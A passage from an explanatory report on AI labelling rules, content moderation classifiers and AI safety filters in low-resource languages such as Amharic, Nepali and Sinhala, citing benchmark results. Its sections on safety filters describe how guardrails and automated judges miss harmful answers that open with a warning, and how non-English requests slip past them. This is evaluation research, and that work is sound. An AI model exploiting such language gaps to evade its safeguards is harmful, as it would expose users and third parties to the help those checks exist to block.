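| Labels for people | On deepfakes and some text about public affairs | On realistic synthetic audio and images | On text, audio, images and video |
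| Covers plain text | Yes | No | Yes |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. The final wording of that change will determine whether those systems must comply in December 2026. In December 2025, the Commission also published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. The draft favours combining several kinds of marks, such as signed metadata and watermarks, because each can fail.

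In these rules, language matters mainly for the labels. The EU requires clear disclosure but doesn't specify which languages a label must use. India requires platforms to publish their terms in English or any of the 22 languages listed in its constitution, which include Nepali, but this duty doesn't cover the labels on individual posts. China's technical standard lets companies label audio with the rhythm of the Morse code for "AI" instead of spoken words. Listeners can understand this label without knowing Chinese, but only if they know what the rhythm means.

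Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. A regulator could argue that a watermark which works in French but not in Maltese isn't effective. But the article doesn't require companies to measure detection separately in each language their systems write, so a company could report one average that hides the difference.

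## Moderation classifiers for what people post

Even when a label or signed record shows how someone made a post, the platform must decide whether the post breaks its rules, and it often uses a classifier to do so. In low-resource languages, classifiers may miss threats and remove harmless posts. In tests published in 2025, a model trained on local posts beat GPT-4o in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, but the researchers still advised against using such models to remove posts automatically.

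### From a post to a decision

Platforms publish little about their systems, but a typical one takes four steps:

1. Software identifies the language of the post.
2. A classifier gives the post a score for each kind of forbidden content, such as hate speech or threats.
3. The system compares the score with one or more thresholds. It may remove the highest-scoring posts at once and send less certain cases to a person.
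4. A moderator reads those cases, along with posts that users have reported, and decides what to do.

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) describes two simpler tools that platforms use alongside classifiers. Keyword filters look for listed words, and hash-matching tools recognise copies of known images.

In an invented example, people write 10,000 posts in one language, and 20 of them are threats:

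| Score | Threats | Harmless posts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 8 | 2 | Software removes the post |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | 8 | 98 | A moderator decides |
| Below 0.60 | 4 | 9,880 | The post stays up |

The software has removed two harmless posts, which silences the people who wrote them, and left four threats online, which can endanger the people they target.

The moderators have 106 posts to read. If nobody at the company reads the language, the software has to decide these cases too. Removing every post scoring above 0.60 would take down 16 threats and 100 harmless posts. Removing only posts scoring above 0.95 would leave 12 threats online.

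### How a wrong language label spreads

Suppose someone types a threat in Nepali using Latin letters: *tyo manchhelai gaubata nikala* ("drive that man out of the village"). The last word looks like the Hindi for "took out", so the software may label the post as Hindi. That mistake can affect every later step:

- The Hindi classifier doesn't recognise *manchhe*, the Nepali word for "person", and gives the post a low score.
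- The score is below the review threshold, so no moderator sees the post.
- If the man reports it, the system sends it to a moderator who reads Hindi. The moderator may not understand it and may leave it up.
- If the company uses this decision as training data, the classifier learns to treat similar threats as harmless.

A wrong language label can also lead to a wrongful removal. In ይህ ቀልድ is killing me (*yih qeld is killing me*, "this joke is killing me"), three of the five words are English. If the software labels the post as English, the classifier may recognize only "is killing me" and give the post a high score for violence. A moderator who reads only English would also understand only those three words.

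A platform that uses a single classifier built on a multilingual encoder doesn't have to choose between a Hindi and a Nepali classifier. But it still needs to know a post's language to find a suitable moderator and set the right threshold. The classifier's training data may also include little Nepali written in Latin letters.

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*. They note that language identification tools often have low accuracy on African social media posts, because people mix languages and may write one language in two scripts. So they built their own tool from a model with further training on text in 511 languages, then fine-tuned it on social media posts. They still asked the annotators to mark any tweet in the wrong language.

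Keyword filters can make mistakes even when a post's language is labelled correctly. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a filter that removed every post containing it would also remove ordinary conversation.

### Studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, studied moderation in four languages or dialect groups. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) was the first study, and the 2025 report by Elswah and colleagues compares all four languages or dialect groups.

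The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff, academics and content creators. They also held roundtables with 39 language technology experts and, for Maghrebi Arabic, focus groups with 25 users and creators. The table shows the main survey results.

| | Maghrebi Arabic | Kiswahili | Tamil | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
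| Countries | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | Kenya, Tanzania | India, Sri Lanka | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia |
| Had content removed or restricted | 41% | 22% | 58% | 42% |
| Worried about removals | 62% | 50% | 78% | 69% |
| Worried about hate speech | 77% | 76% | 82% | 77% |

The survey shows that many people worry about both errors at once, but its figures don't measure how often platforms make mistakes. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the respondents aren't a random sample of users. Some of the removed posts may also have broken the rules, and Kiswahili speakers often gave this as the reason for removal.

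The interviews give more detail about how errors happen. In the Tamil study, moderators reviewed English machine translations of posts without being told the original language. A representative of one company said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. A translation can turn an insult into a neutral word, or the reverse, and a moderator who sees only the translation can't correct the error.

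Companies also assign moderators to dialects they don't know well. A Tunisian moderator might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans moderate most Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. Moderators said they had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each case in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

Some failures come from the platforms' rules. Tamil speakers said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because the companies' US-based policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators said they had to leave some harmful posts online because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent in the policy. A more accurate classifier would fix neither problem, because it would apply the same rules more consistently.

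Rules that vary by country also make moderation difficult. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a stimulant plant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Moderators said they often forgot which rule applied where. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies mainly on human moderators and takes each country's context into account, but it has only three million users.

Experts in all four languages described a shortage of classifier training text that resembles real posts. Much of the Tamil text comes from formal sources such as government documents, while people online often write spoken Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English. Young Kiswahili speakers use Sheng, a variety whose vocabulary changes quickly. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages and argue in *Think Outside the Data* that the causes go beyond missing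 data.

Users adapt to what they think moderation software can detect. Some Tamil speakers put spaces between characters to avoid removal, and some Quechua speakers use Quechua for posts that a platform might remove in Spanish. The Quechua tactic suggests that moderation in that language is weak, but it also lets people speak more freely. Better Quechua classifiers could protect more people from abuse, but could also make political censorship easier.

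### Facebook in Ethiopia

The best-documented case of weak moderation in a low-resource language is Facebook's record in Ethiopia during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. The evidence covers several failures, only some of which involve classifiers.

According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that the company's hate-speech algorithm couldn't adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. This mattered because the algorithm detected 97% of the hate speech that Facebook removed overall. Crisis Group's account doesn't include the algorithm's performance in Tigrinya. Amnesty International (2023) reviewed internal documents and concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, knew its safety measures in Ethiopia were inadequate.

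Global Witness, a campaign group, worked with the legal nonprofit Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen to test whether Facebook would detect Amharic hate speech in advertisements. Facebook approved the advertisements. Global Witness told Meta about the failures and then submitted two more hateful advertisements in Amharic, which Facebook also approved, the NZ Herald reported. The test shows that clear violations could pass, but it doesn't measure how often Facebook detects hate speech in ordinary posts, which may go through a different system.

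Meta said the advertisements should not have been approved and that both machines and people make mistakes. In Ndegwa and Smith (2021), *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, two Meta directors wrote that the country had been one of the company's highest priorities for more than two years, although less than 10% of its people used Facebook. In a statement quoted by Media Matters, the company also said it had added reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. These statements describe staff and investment but don't show how many harmful posts Facebook caught.

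#### The killing of Meareg Amare

On 3 November 2021, a group of men shot dead Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. Facebook posts had named him, shown his photo and accused him of supporting the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported two posts about a month earlier, and Facebook didn't remove either before the killing, according to an article on allAfrica by supporters of the son's legal case.

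If that account is right, the classifier was not the only thing that failed, because a moderator can act on a reported post even if the software gave it a low score. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) adds that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals could hurt its user engagement metrics. That would be a business decision, which better language technology would not change.

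#### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, the Amnesty legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Their main claim is that Facebook's recommendation system amplified hateful posts. They are asking for a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the case because it isn't registered as a company there. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025, as The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports. Gathimba explains that the court relied on the fact that Facebook was using a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed the case. The contractor, Sama, stopped that work in March 2023.

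The April ruling settled only where the claimants could sue. As of 11 November 2026, the court hadn't decided whether Meta was responsible for any harm, and it was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence the next day. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray has collapsed, so Facebook's ability to moderate Ethiopian languages again matters for people's safety.

### Sri Lanka and Sinhala

People in Sri Lanka have experienced both kinds of error. During anti-Muslim violence near Kandy in March 2018, people spread hate speech and rumours in Sinhala on Facebook, and the government temporarily blocked the site. Facebook apologised in 2020, after a human rights assessment it had commissioned found that the platform may have contributed to the violence. Tamil speakers also worry about removals. Elswah and colleagues found that some crop images or blur symbols connected with the Sri Lankan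 civil war to get past filters. If a platform responded to the 2018 violence by lowering its removal threshold in every local language, it could make these removals more common.

### Datasets and scores

Researchers need reliably labelled posts to train and test a classifier. The AfriHate dataset has 4,958 tweets in Amharic and about 5,000 each in Tigrinya and Oromo. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. A tweet counts as hateful if it attacks people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, politics or religion, and as abusive if it is offensive but doesn't target such a characteristic.

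Even native speakers often disagreed. Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement with a form of kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 if everyone always agrees:

κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

Annotators picking among the three labels at random would agree a third of the time. Against that baseline, Tigrinya's kappa of 0.46 means that two annotators gave the same label about 64% of the time, and the kappa of 0.63 for Amharic and Oromo means they did so about 75% of the time. When agreement is this low, some of a classifier's apparent errors are cases where people disagree about the right label.

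The table compares AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder for African languages, with GPT-4o. The team fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L on the training tweets in all 15 languages and put 20 labelled examples in GPT-4o's prompt. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all three classes, and "hate F1" is the F1 for hateful tweets only. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Language | Kappa | Macro-F1, fine-tuned | Macro-F1, GPT-4o | Hate F1, fine-tuned | Hate F1, GPT-4o |
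|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.63 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Oromo | 0.63 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.68 | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |

The fine-tuned model was better in the three main languages of the Ethiopian case, with the largest lead in Tigrinya. GPT-4o was better in Somali and Yoruba, mainly because the fine-tuned model missed or mislabelled so much hate speech. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that prompting works better when there are few hateful examples to train on, but that can't be the whole explanation. The Yoruba data has only 150 hateful examples and the Zulu data has 147, yet in Zulu the fine-tuned model had a hate F1 of 79.6, against 67.8 for GPT-4o.

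The fine-tuned scores in this table come from one training run. The paper's main results, averaged over five runs, are higher for some languages, such as Oromo (77.6). Those figures appear to give more weight to the larger classes, which hides the model's weak F1 of 48.9 on abusive Oromo tweets.

None of these scores shows how a classifier would perform on a whole platform. The researchers searched for tweets with hateful and abusive keywords, so 45% of the Amharic tweets are hateful. As with the student essays in the Kazakh example, the base rate affects how many flags are correct. If a classifier caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 87% of its flags would be correct on this collection, but fewer than 8% would be on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful. This supports the researchers' advice to have native or near-native speakers check a model's decisions.

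Older Amharic datasets are larger. *EthioLLM* (2024) combined several of them into a collection of about 52,000 entries and used another 12,800 entries in Oromo. The original teams may have defined hate speech differently, so a model trained on the combined data could learn conflicting rules.

The main public dataset for Sinhala is SOLD, which has 10,000 tweets labelled as offensive or not offensive. It also marks the words that made a tweet offensive, which helps researchers check whether a classifier relies on those words. Scores on SOLD aren't comparable with those on AfriHate, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three. A model that does well on SOLD may be unable to tell a rude joke from an attack on an ethnic group, since both count as offensive.

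Ghimire and Shrestha (2025), in *Bilingual fake-news detection in low-resource media*, fine-tuned XLM-R on Nepali and English news and report 99.53% accuracy in separating real articles from fake ones, using a collection of 16,000 articles, half of them fake. The classifier may partly have learned the style of particular publishers, and news articles look very different from short posts in Latin letters. Detecting fake news is also a different task from detecting threats, so the result is almost no evidence of whether a platform can detect a threat in Nepali.

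### Have large models narrowed the gap since 2025?

Large models have probably improved at this task since AfriHate tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but those results can't show by how much. Current models are far more capable in general, and some, such as Gemma 4, also split Amharic into far fewer tokens.

Adding 20 examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score in Tigrinya from 45.8 to 59.6, averaged over five prompts. A company could therefore improve a large model's moderation by giving it a few well-chosen local posts, without training a new classifier. Open models scored lower. With 20 examples, Gemma 2 27B scored 53.4 in Tigrinya and 48.9 in Oromo.

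Newer local models have also appeared. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) adapted an encoder to African social media posts and used AfriHate as one of its tests. A fair comparison would need to include both these models and the latest large ones.

A new test of moderation classifiers would need new posts, because the AfriHate tweets and labels have been public since 2025. A newer language model may have seen them in training and could score well partly from memory. Researchers could collect fresh posts, include Latin-letter and mixed-language writing, and have several native speakers label them. They should report missed harm and wrongful removals separately, because two models with the same macro-F1 can make very different mistakes.

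Even if a large model is more accurate, cost may limit its use. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 20-word post takes about 180 tokens in Amharic and 25 in English. A prompt containing the post and 20 examples of the same length would take about 3,800 tokens in Amharic and 500 in English. A platform could reduce the cost by using a small local classifier for most posts and a large model for uncertain ones, but threats that the small classifier scored as harmless would never reach the large model.

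## Safety filters on AI systems

Safety filters can block harmful requests to an AI system or harmful answers from it. In a 2026 test of eight open filters in ten African languages, seven scored lower than they did in English, and only two clearly beat the score a filter would get by flagging everything. Another filter did almost as well in Sinhala and Hausa as in English, but it was tested on machine-translated requests, which may differ from what people write themselves.

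### Filters, refusals and moderation

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which changes the model itself. A safety filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, so a company can replace it without retraining the chatbot. A business that runs an open model can add its own filter.

Safety filters resemble the classifiers that platforms use to moderate posts, but companies get less feedback on a filter's mistakes. Chatbot conversations are private, and people rarely report an answer that gave them the harmful help they asked for. The filter also has to decide within seconds, usually without a human reviewer.

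Safeguards can be weaker in low-resource languages than in English, although *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports the reverse for 22 of 61 model configurations.

### One request in Amharic

Suppose someone asks a chatbot የጎረቤቴን የባንክ የይለፍ ቃል እንዴት ማግኘት እችላለሁ? (*yegorebeten yebank yeyilef qal indet magignet ichilalehu*, "how can I get my neighbour's bank password?"). A system with filters on both sides would take four steps:

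1. An input filter reads the Amharic request. If it flags the request, the person gets a standard refusal and the chatbot never receives the question.
2. Otherwise, the chatbot reads the request and writes an answer. Its own training may lead it to refuse.
3. An output filter reads the answer, usually together with the request, because a short answer may look harmless without the question.
4. The system shows the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

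The input filter has to identify more than the topic. A customer who has forgotten their own password would use most of the same words, so a filter that recognised only "bank" and "password" would treat both requests alike. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is built on a version of Llama 3.1. At the average rate for the Llama 3 tokenizer, it would split this seven-word request into about 83 tokens, compared with about 10 for the English version.

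A chatbot's answer might begin ይህ ሕገወጥ ነው (*yih higewet new*, "this is illegal") and then explain how to commit the illegal act. An output filter with weak Amharic might recognise the warning and miss the explanation. The chatbot might also answer partly or wholly in English, so the filter can't assume that the answer is in the language of the request.

### Which languages the tests cover

The best-known open filters support few low-resource languages. Llama Guard covers English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced a filter for 17 languages, trained on 1.91 million exchanges between people and language models, and a benchmark of about 29,000 items. Hindi is the only South Asian language that either filter covers, and neither covers an African language.

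Most of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated. Its benchmark combines real multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a newer filter. *HaloGuard 1.0* also warns that filters can learn to treat a request as more dangerous just because it is in a non-Latin script. Such a filter could block harmless questions in Amharic or Nepali and still appear to have a high detection rate in those languages.

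Some newer tests avoid translation. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write requests and answers directly in each language, using rules taken from local AI regulations. Native speakers checked samples and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. The benchmark has 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish, but not Amharic, Nepali or Sinhala.

### Ten African languages

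In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight filters on conversations about African concerns. They started with English questions from a Google-led project involving 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other specialists from six African countries. One question was about young Nigerian smokers' belief that their age protects them from harm.

For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages, and native speakers checked 20 pairs of rules and conversations in each of four languages. Translations were kept or discarded based on an automatic quality score.

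The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-3.1 and Llama 3.3, appear at the bottom for comparison.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
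| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

If half of the conversations break the rules, as the test's construction suggests, a filter that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of about 67. When everything is in an African language, only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat that score. These two filters and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard can accept a new set of rules. The other five have fixed categories of harm, so they may miss violations of local rules in any language. This mismatch partly explains their low scores in English, so the drop from English to the African languages is better evidence of a language problem than low scores alone.

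PolyGuard was the only filter that had a higher F1 score in the African languages than in English, and it also missed fewer violations in them. The F1 score doesn't show whether PolyGuard distinguished harmful from harmless text better in those languages or flagged more of both, which would block more harmless conversations.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than the smaller one when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that safety training fitted the larger model too closely to English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose models behind the two filters show the same pattern, with the larger scoring 64.6 and the smaller 75.4. Leaving the rules in English raised the larger filter's score from 52.0 to 81.5, so it probably had more trouble with the translated rules than with the conversations.

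Poor translation may have contributed. Before filtering, translation quality averaged 92.4 out of 100 for the Igbo conversations but only 42.6 for the Igbo rules. Discarding poor translations left 39 test items in Nyanja, compared with 435 in Swahili. When everything was translated, the average error rate was 44% in Nyanja and 24% in Swahili. The exact Nyanja figure is uncertain because, with 39 items, chance could move one model's error rate by about 16 points in either direction.

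### Sinhala and Hausa

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe the company Repello AI's safety filter for 100 languages. They fine-tuned the encoder XLM-R on safety data in 13 languages, including English, Hindi, Tamil and Swahili, and tested it in 11 others. The larger version's average F1 over six test sets was 86.3 in English, 84.1 in Sinhala and 83.9 in Hausa. The results by language don't include Nepali or Amharic, though XLM-R's pretraining covered both.

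Those averages hide how the filter treats harmless requests. Two of the test sets, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter can't have false positives on them. Precision is always 100%, and F1 can be converted into a detection rate:

detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

JBB-Behaviors, by contrast, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. Flagging all 200 would give an F1 of 66.7.

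| Language | Caught, StrongREJECT | Caught, HarmBench | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.0% | 76.8% | 78.1 |
| Marathi | 92.3% | 80.2% | 73.4 |
| Sinhala | 89.1% | 73.0% | 72.7 |
| Hausa | 84.0% | 79.5% | 71.5 |
| Thai | 91.7% | 76.8% | 68.6 |

CREST caught most harmful requests in Sinhala and Hausa, but its F1 scores on JBB-Behaviors are only slightly higher than it would get by flagging everything. If it caught 85 of the 100 harmful Sinhala requests, an F1 of 72.7 would mean it also flagged 49 of the harmless ones. Ordinary requests should cause fewer false positives, because the harmless requests in this set were written to resemble harmful ones.

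Filters transferred well between languages. One trained only on Hindi had an F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained filter was slightly better than the Sindhi-trained one. Transfer should be easier for safety filters than for AI-text detectors, because harm depends mainly on what a request means.

However, all the non-English versions of these six test sets are machine-translated. A filter trained on translated safety data and tested on more of it may do worse when people use slang, mix languages or write Sinhala in Latin letters. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the problem and point to the larger version's F1 of 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally specific material that they didn't translate.

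### The joint test by government institutes

In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They aimed to build a shared way of testing models across languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They tested the models' own refusals, without a separate filter, and compared human judgements with those of a third language model.

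*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate.

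Some Telugu answers had nothing to do with the question, and annotators marked many of these as harmless, so a harmless rating didn't always mean that the model had refused. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The Telugu team noted that no available large model listed Telugu as a supported language, yet the two models very rarely responded that they didn't understand.

#### Automated judges

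Developers use language models as judges because paying people to read thousands of answers in each language is slow and expensive. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

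The amount of data in a language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The teams also didn't all use the same prompts. The Farsi team used 248 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime, while some others also used a category that caused most of the disagreements in their languages. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and 8% disagreement on whether they were refusals, so the overall figures may mix the two questions.

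A judge can also have a low disagreement rate while missing nearly all the unsafe answers. In Farsi, people marked 27 of 496 answers as unacceptable, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 95% of the time. The actual judge accepted some Farsi answers that were mostly safe but contained unsafe details.

Answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information caused the most disagreement. In Telugu, the judge accepted steps for misusing someone's likeness in an advertisement because the answer ended with a discussion of ethics. The judge also had trouble recognising refusals. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation because a direct "no" can seem impolite, and the judge tended to miss refusals that didn't come at the beginning. In Kiswahili, it labelled an answer that opened with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as "no refusal".

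Human judgements were uncertain too. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one annotator. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Some of the 15% disagreement in Telugu may therefore be human error. Both tested models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better, but developers are still concerned. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites the gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

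A filter trained on such a judge's labels can learn the same mistakes, and testing the filter with the same judge wouldn't reveal them.

### Finding factual errors in South African languages

Companies can also use a language model to check whether another model's answer is true. In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested this in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They took statements from the South African government's website, which publishes the same information in several languages, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduce errors. One altered statement gives people two years to claim unemployment benefits instead of six months. Native or near-native speakers checked a sample of 500 statements in each language.

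Each language had 3,500 statements, half of them false. The table shows four models' F1 scores for identifying the false ones. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |

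Llama 3.1's F1 score for detecting errors fell from 72 in English to an average of 55 in the four languages. Ralethe and Buys report this relative drop as models detecting up to 23.6% fewer errors than in English, but F1 is not a count of missed errors. Measured more directly, the models missed about a fifth of the false statements they had caught in English. They rarely rejected a true statement that they had accepted in English. The main risk to a person relying on such a checker in Sepedi would therefore be the errors it missed.

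Giving the models up to five relevant facts with each statement cut the average gap with English by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4, based on the scores for each model, though the paper reports a reduction of 59.4%. Ralethe and Buys call this improvement an upper limit because a real system would often fail to find the right facts.

These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may have a smaller gap. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims in eight better-resourced languages. Every model performed best in English, and the gap was largest in the two smallest models. Llama-3B had an AUC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic.

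The small model's internal activity contained more information about the Arabic claims than its answers did. A simple classifier using that activity reached an AUC of 0.871. Ahmad and colleagues then adjusted the activity to align with the English pattern, without retraining the model, which raised the model's AUC in Arabic to 0.841. The method needs the same claims in both languages, and the team hasn't shown that it works in a language the model can barely process.

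### Translating into English first

A company can also translate the request and the answer into English and run an English filter on the translations. The user still receives the original answer, so any watermark in it remains.

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on IndicSafe, a safety dataset in Indian languages, using both the original texts and English translations. They tested the other filters only on the translations, because most don't support the original languages.

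| Filter | F1, original languages | F1, English translation |
|---|---|---|
| CREST-Base | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST-Large | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 82.2 |
| WalledGuard | – | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | – | 91.4 |

Translation raised CREST's score by about 3 points, but its larger benefit is that a company can choose a better filter. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 91.4 on the translations, almost 10 points more than CREST-Large on the originals. Even WalledGuard, a small filter built only for English, scored 88.1. For the Amharic password request, an English filter would also have far fewer tokens to process, though translation takes time and computing power.

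Translating text before filtering it improves accuracy but can lose meaning. The Hausa word *aboki* would probably become "friend" in English even when the writer meant it as an insult. If software mistakes Nepali in Latin letters for Hindi, the translation may drop the words that made a message threatening. Ahmad and colleagues also note that checking claims through translation itself creates differences between languages.

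Translation tends to be least reliable in the languages with the fewest alternatives to it. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, from their benchmark because Google's translations scored close to zero out of 100. They translated from English into Tumbuka, and translation in the other direction may work better. The score also came from a GPT model, which may be poor at Tumbuka.

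A company could check both the original request and its translation, and block the request if either is flagged. This would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes rarely overlapped, the company would block almost 4% of harmless requests. To measure the real rate in Amharic, the company would need several hundred harmless requests written by Amharic speakers.

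## The argument that English-built tools leave blind spots

Critics argue that AI errors and misuse go unnoticed more often in low-resource languages because developers built the checking tools mainly for English. Part of this argument is well supported, as none of five widely used commercial AI-text detectors lists support for Nepali, Sinhala or Amharic. There is less evidence about how much AI text people produce in these languages, or how well teachers, journalists and other readers make up for the missing tools.

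### Three kinds of blind spot

People use the term "blind spot" for three different situations:

- *Nobody offers a tool.* Turnitin, whose software many universities use, produces no AI report on an essay in Nepali. Machine-written essays pass, but no honest student gets a false flag.
- *People use an untested tool.* A teacher who pastes a Nepali essay into an English detector may get a score, but nobody knows how often such scores are wrong.
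- *Researchers tested a tool and found it weak.* TMR RoBERTa flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. A university that knows this can choose another detector or do without one.

A test may also cover only one kind of writing. The detectors in IndicDetect, for example, remain untested on most Hindi in Latin letters.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

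1. People use AI widely in low-resource languages.
2. The tools for checking AI systems and their output are missing, untested or weaker in those languages.
3. No other check fills the gap.
4. Therefore, errors and misuse go unnoticed more often in those languages than in English.

Erdocia and Walsh make a similar case about false information, which they say can circulate longest in the languages with the least moderation, fact-checking and language technology. They call this a "structural protection gap" and argue that generative AI widens it by making disinformation easy to write in many languages at once.

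The conclusion compares languages, so it requires evidence that detectors miss a larger share of AI text in Nepali than in English, not just that they make mistakes in Nepali. The difference must also be large enough that a smaller amount of AI text in Nepali doesn't cancel it out.

### How much AI text there is outside English

National usage figures can't show how much people use AI in a particular language. Ozaman cites data from the analytics company StatCounter in which ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of AI-chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan in September 2026. These shares don't show how many people use the chatbots or whether they write in Kazakh, Russian or English. Figures for Nepal, Sri Lanka or Ethiopia would have the same limits. If a student in Kathmandu asks a chatbot for an essay in English, that counts as AI use in Nepal, but an English detector can check the essay.

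Web pages give a more direct measure by language. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated how many contained text that AI had written or edited:

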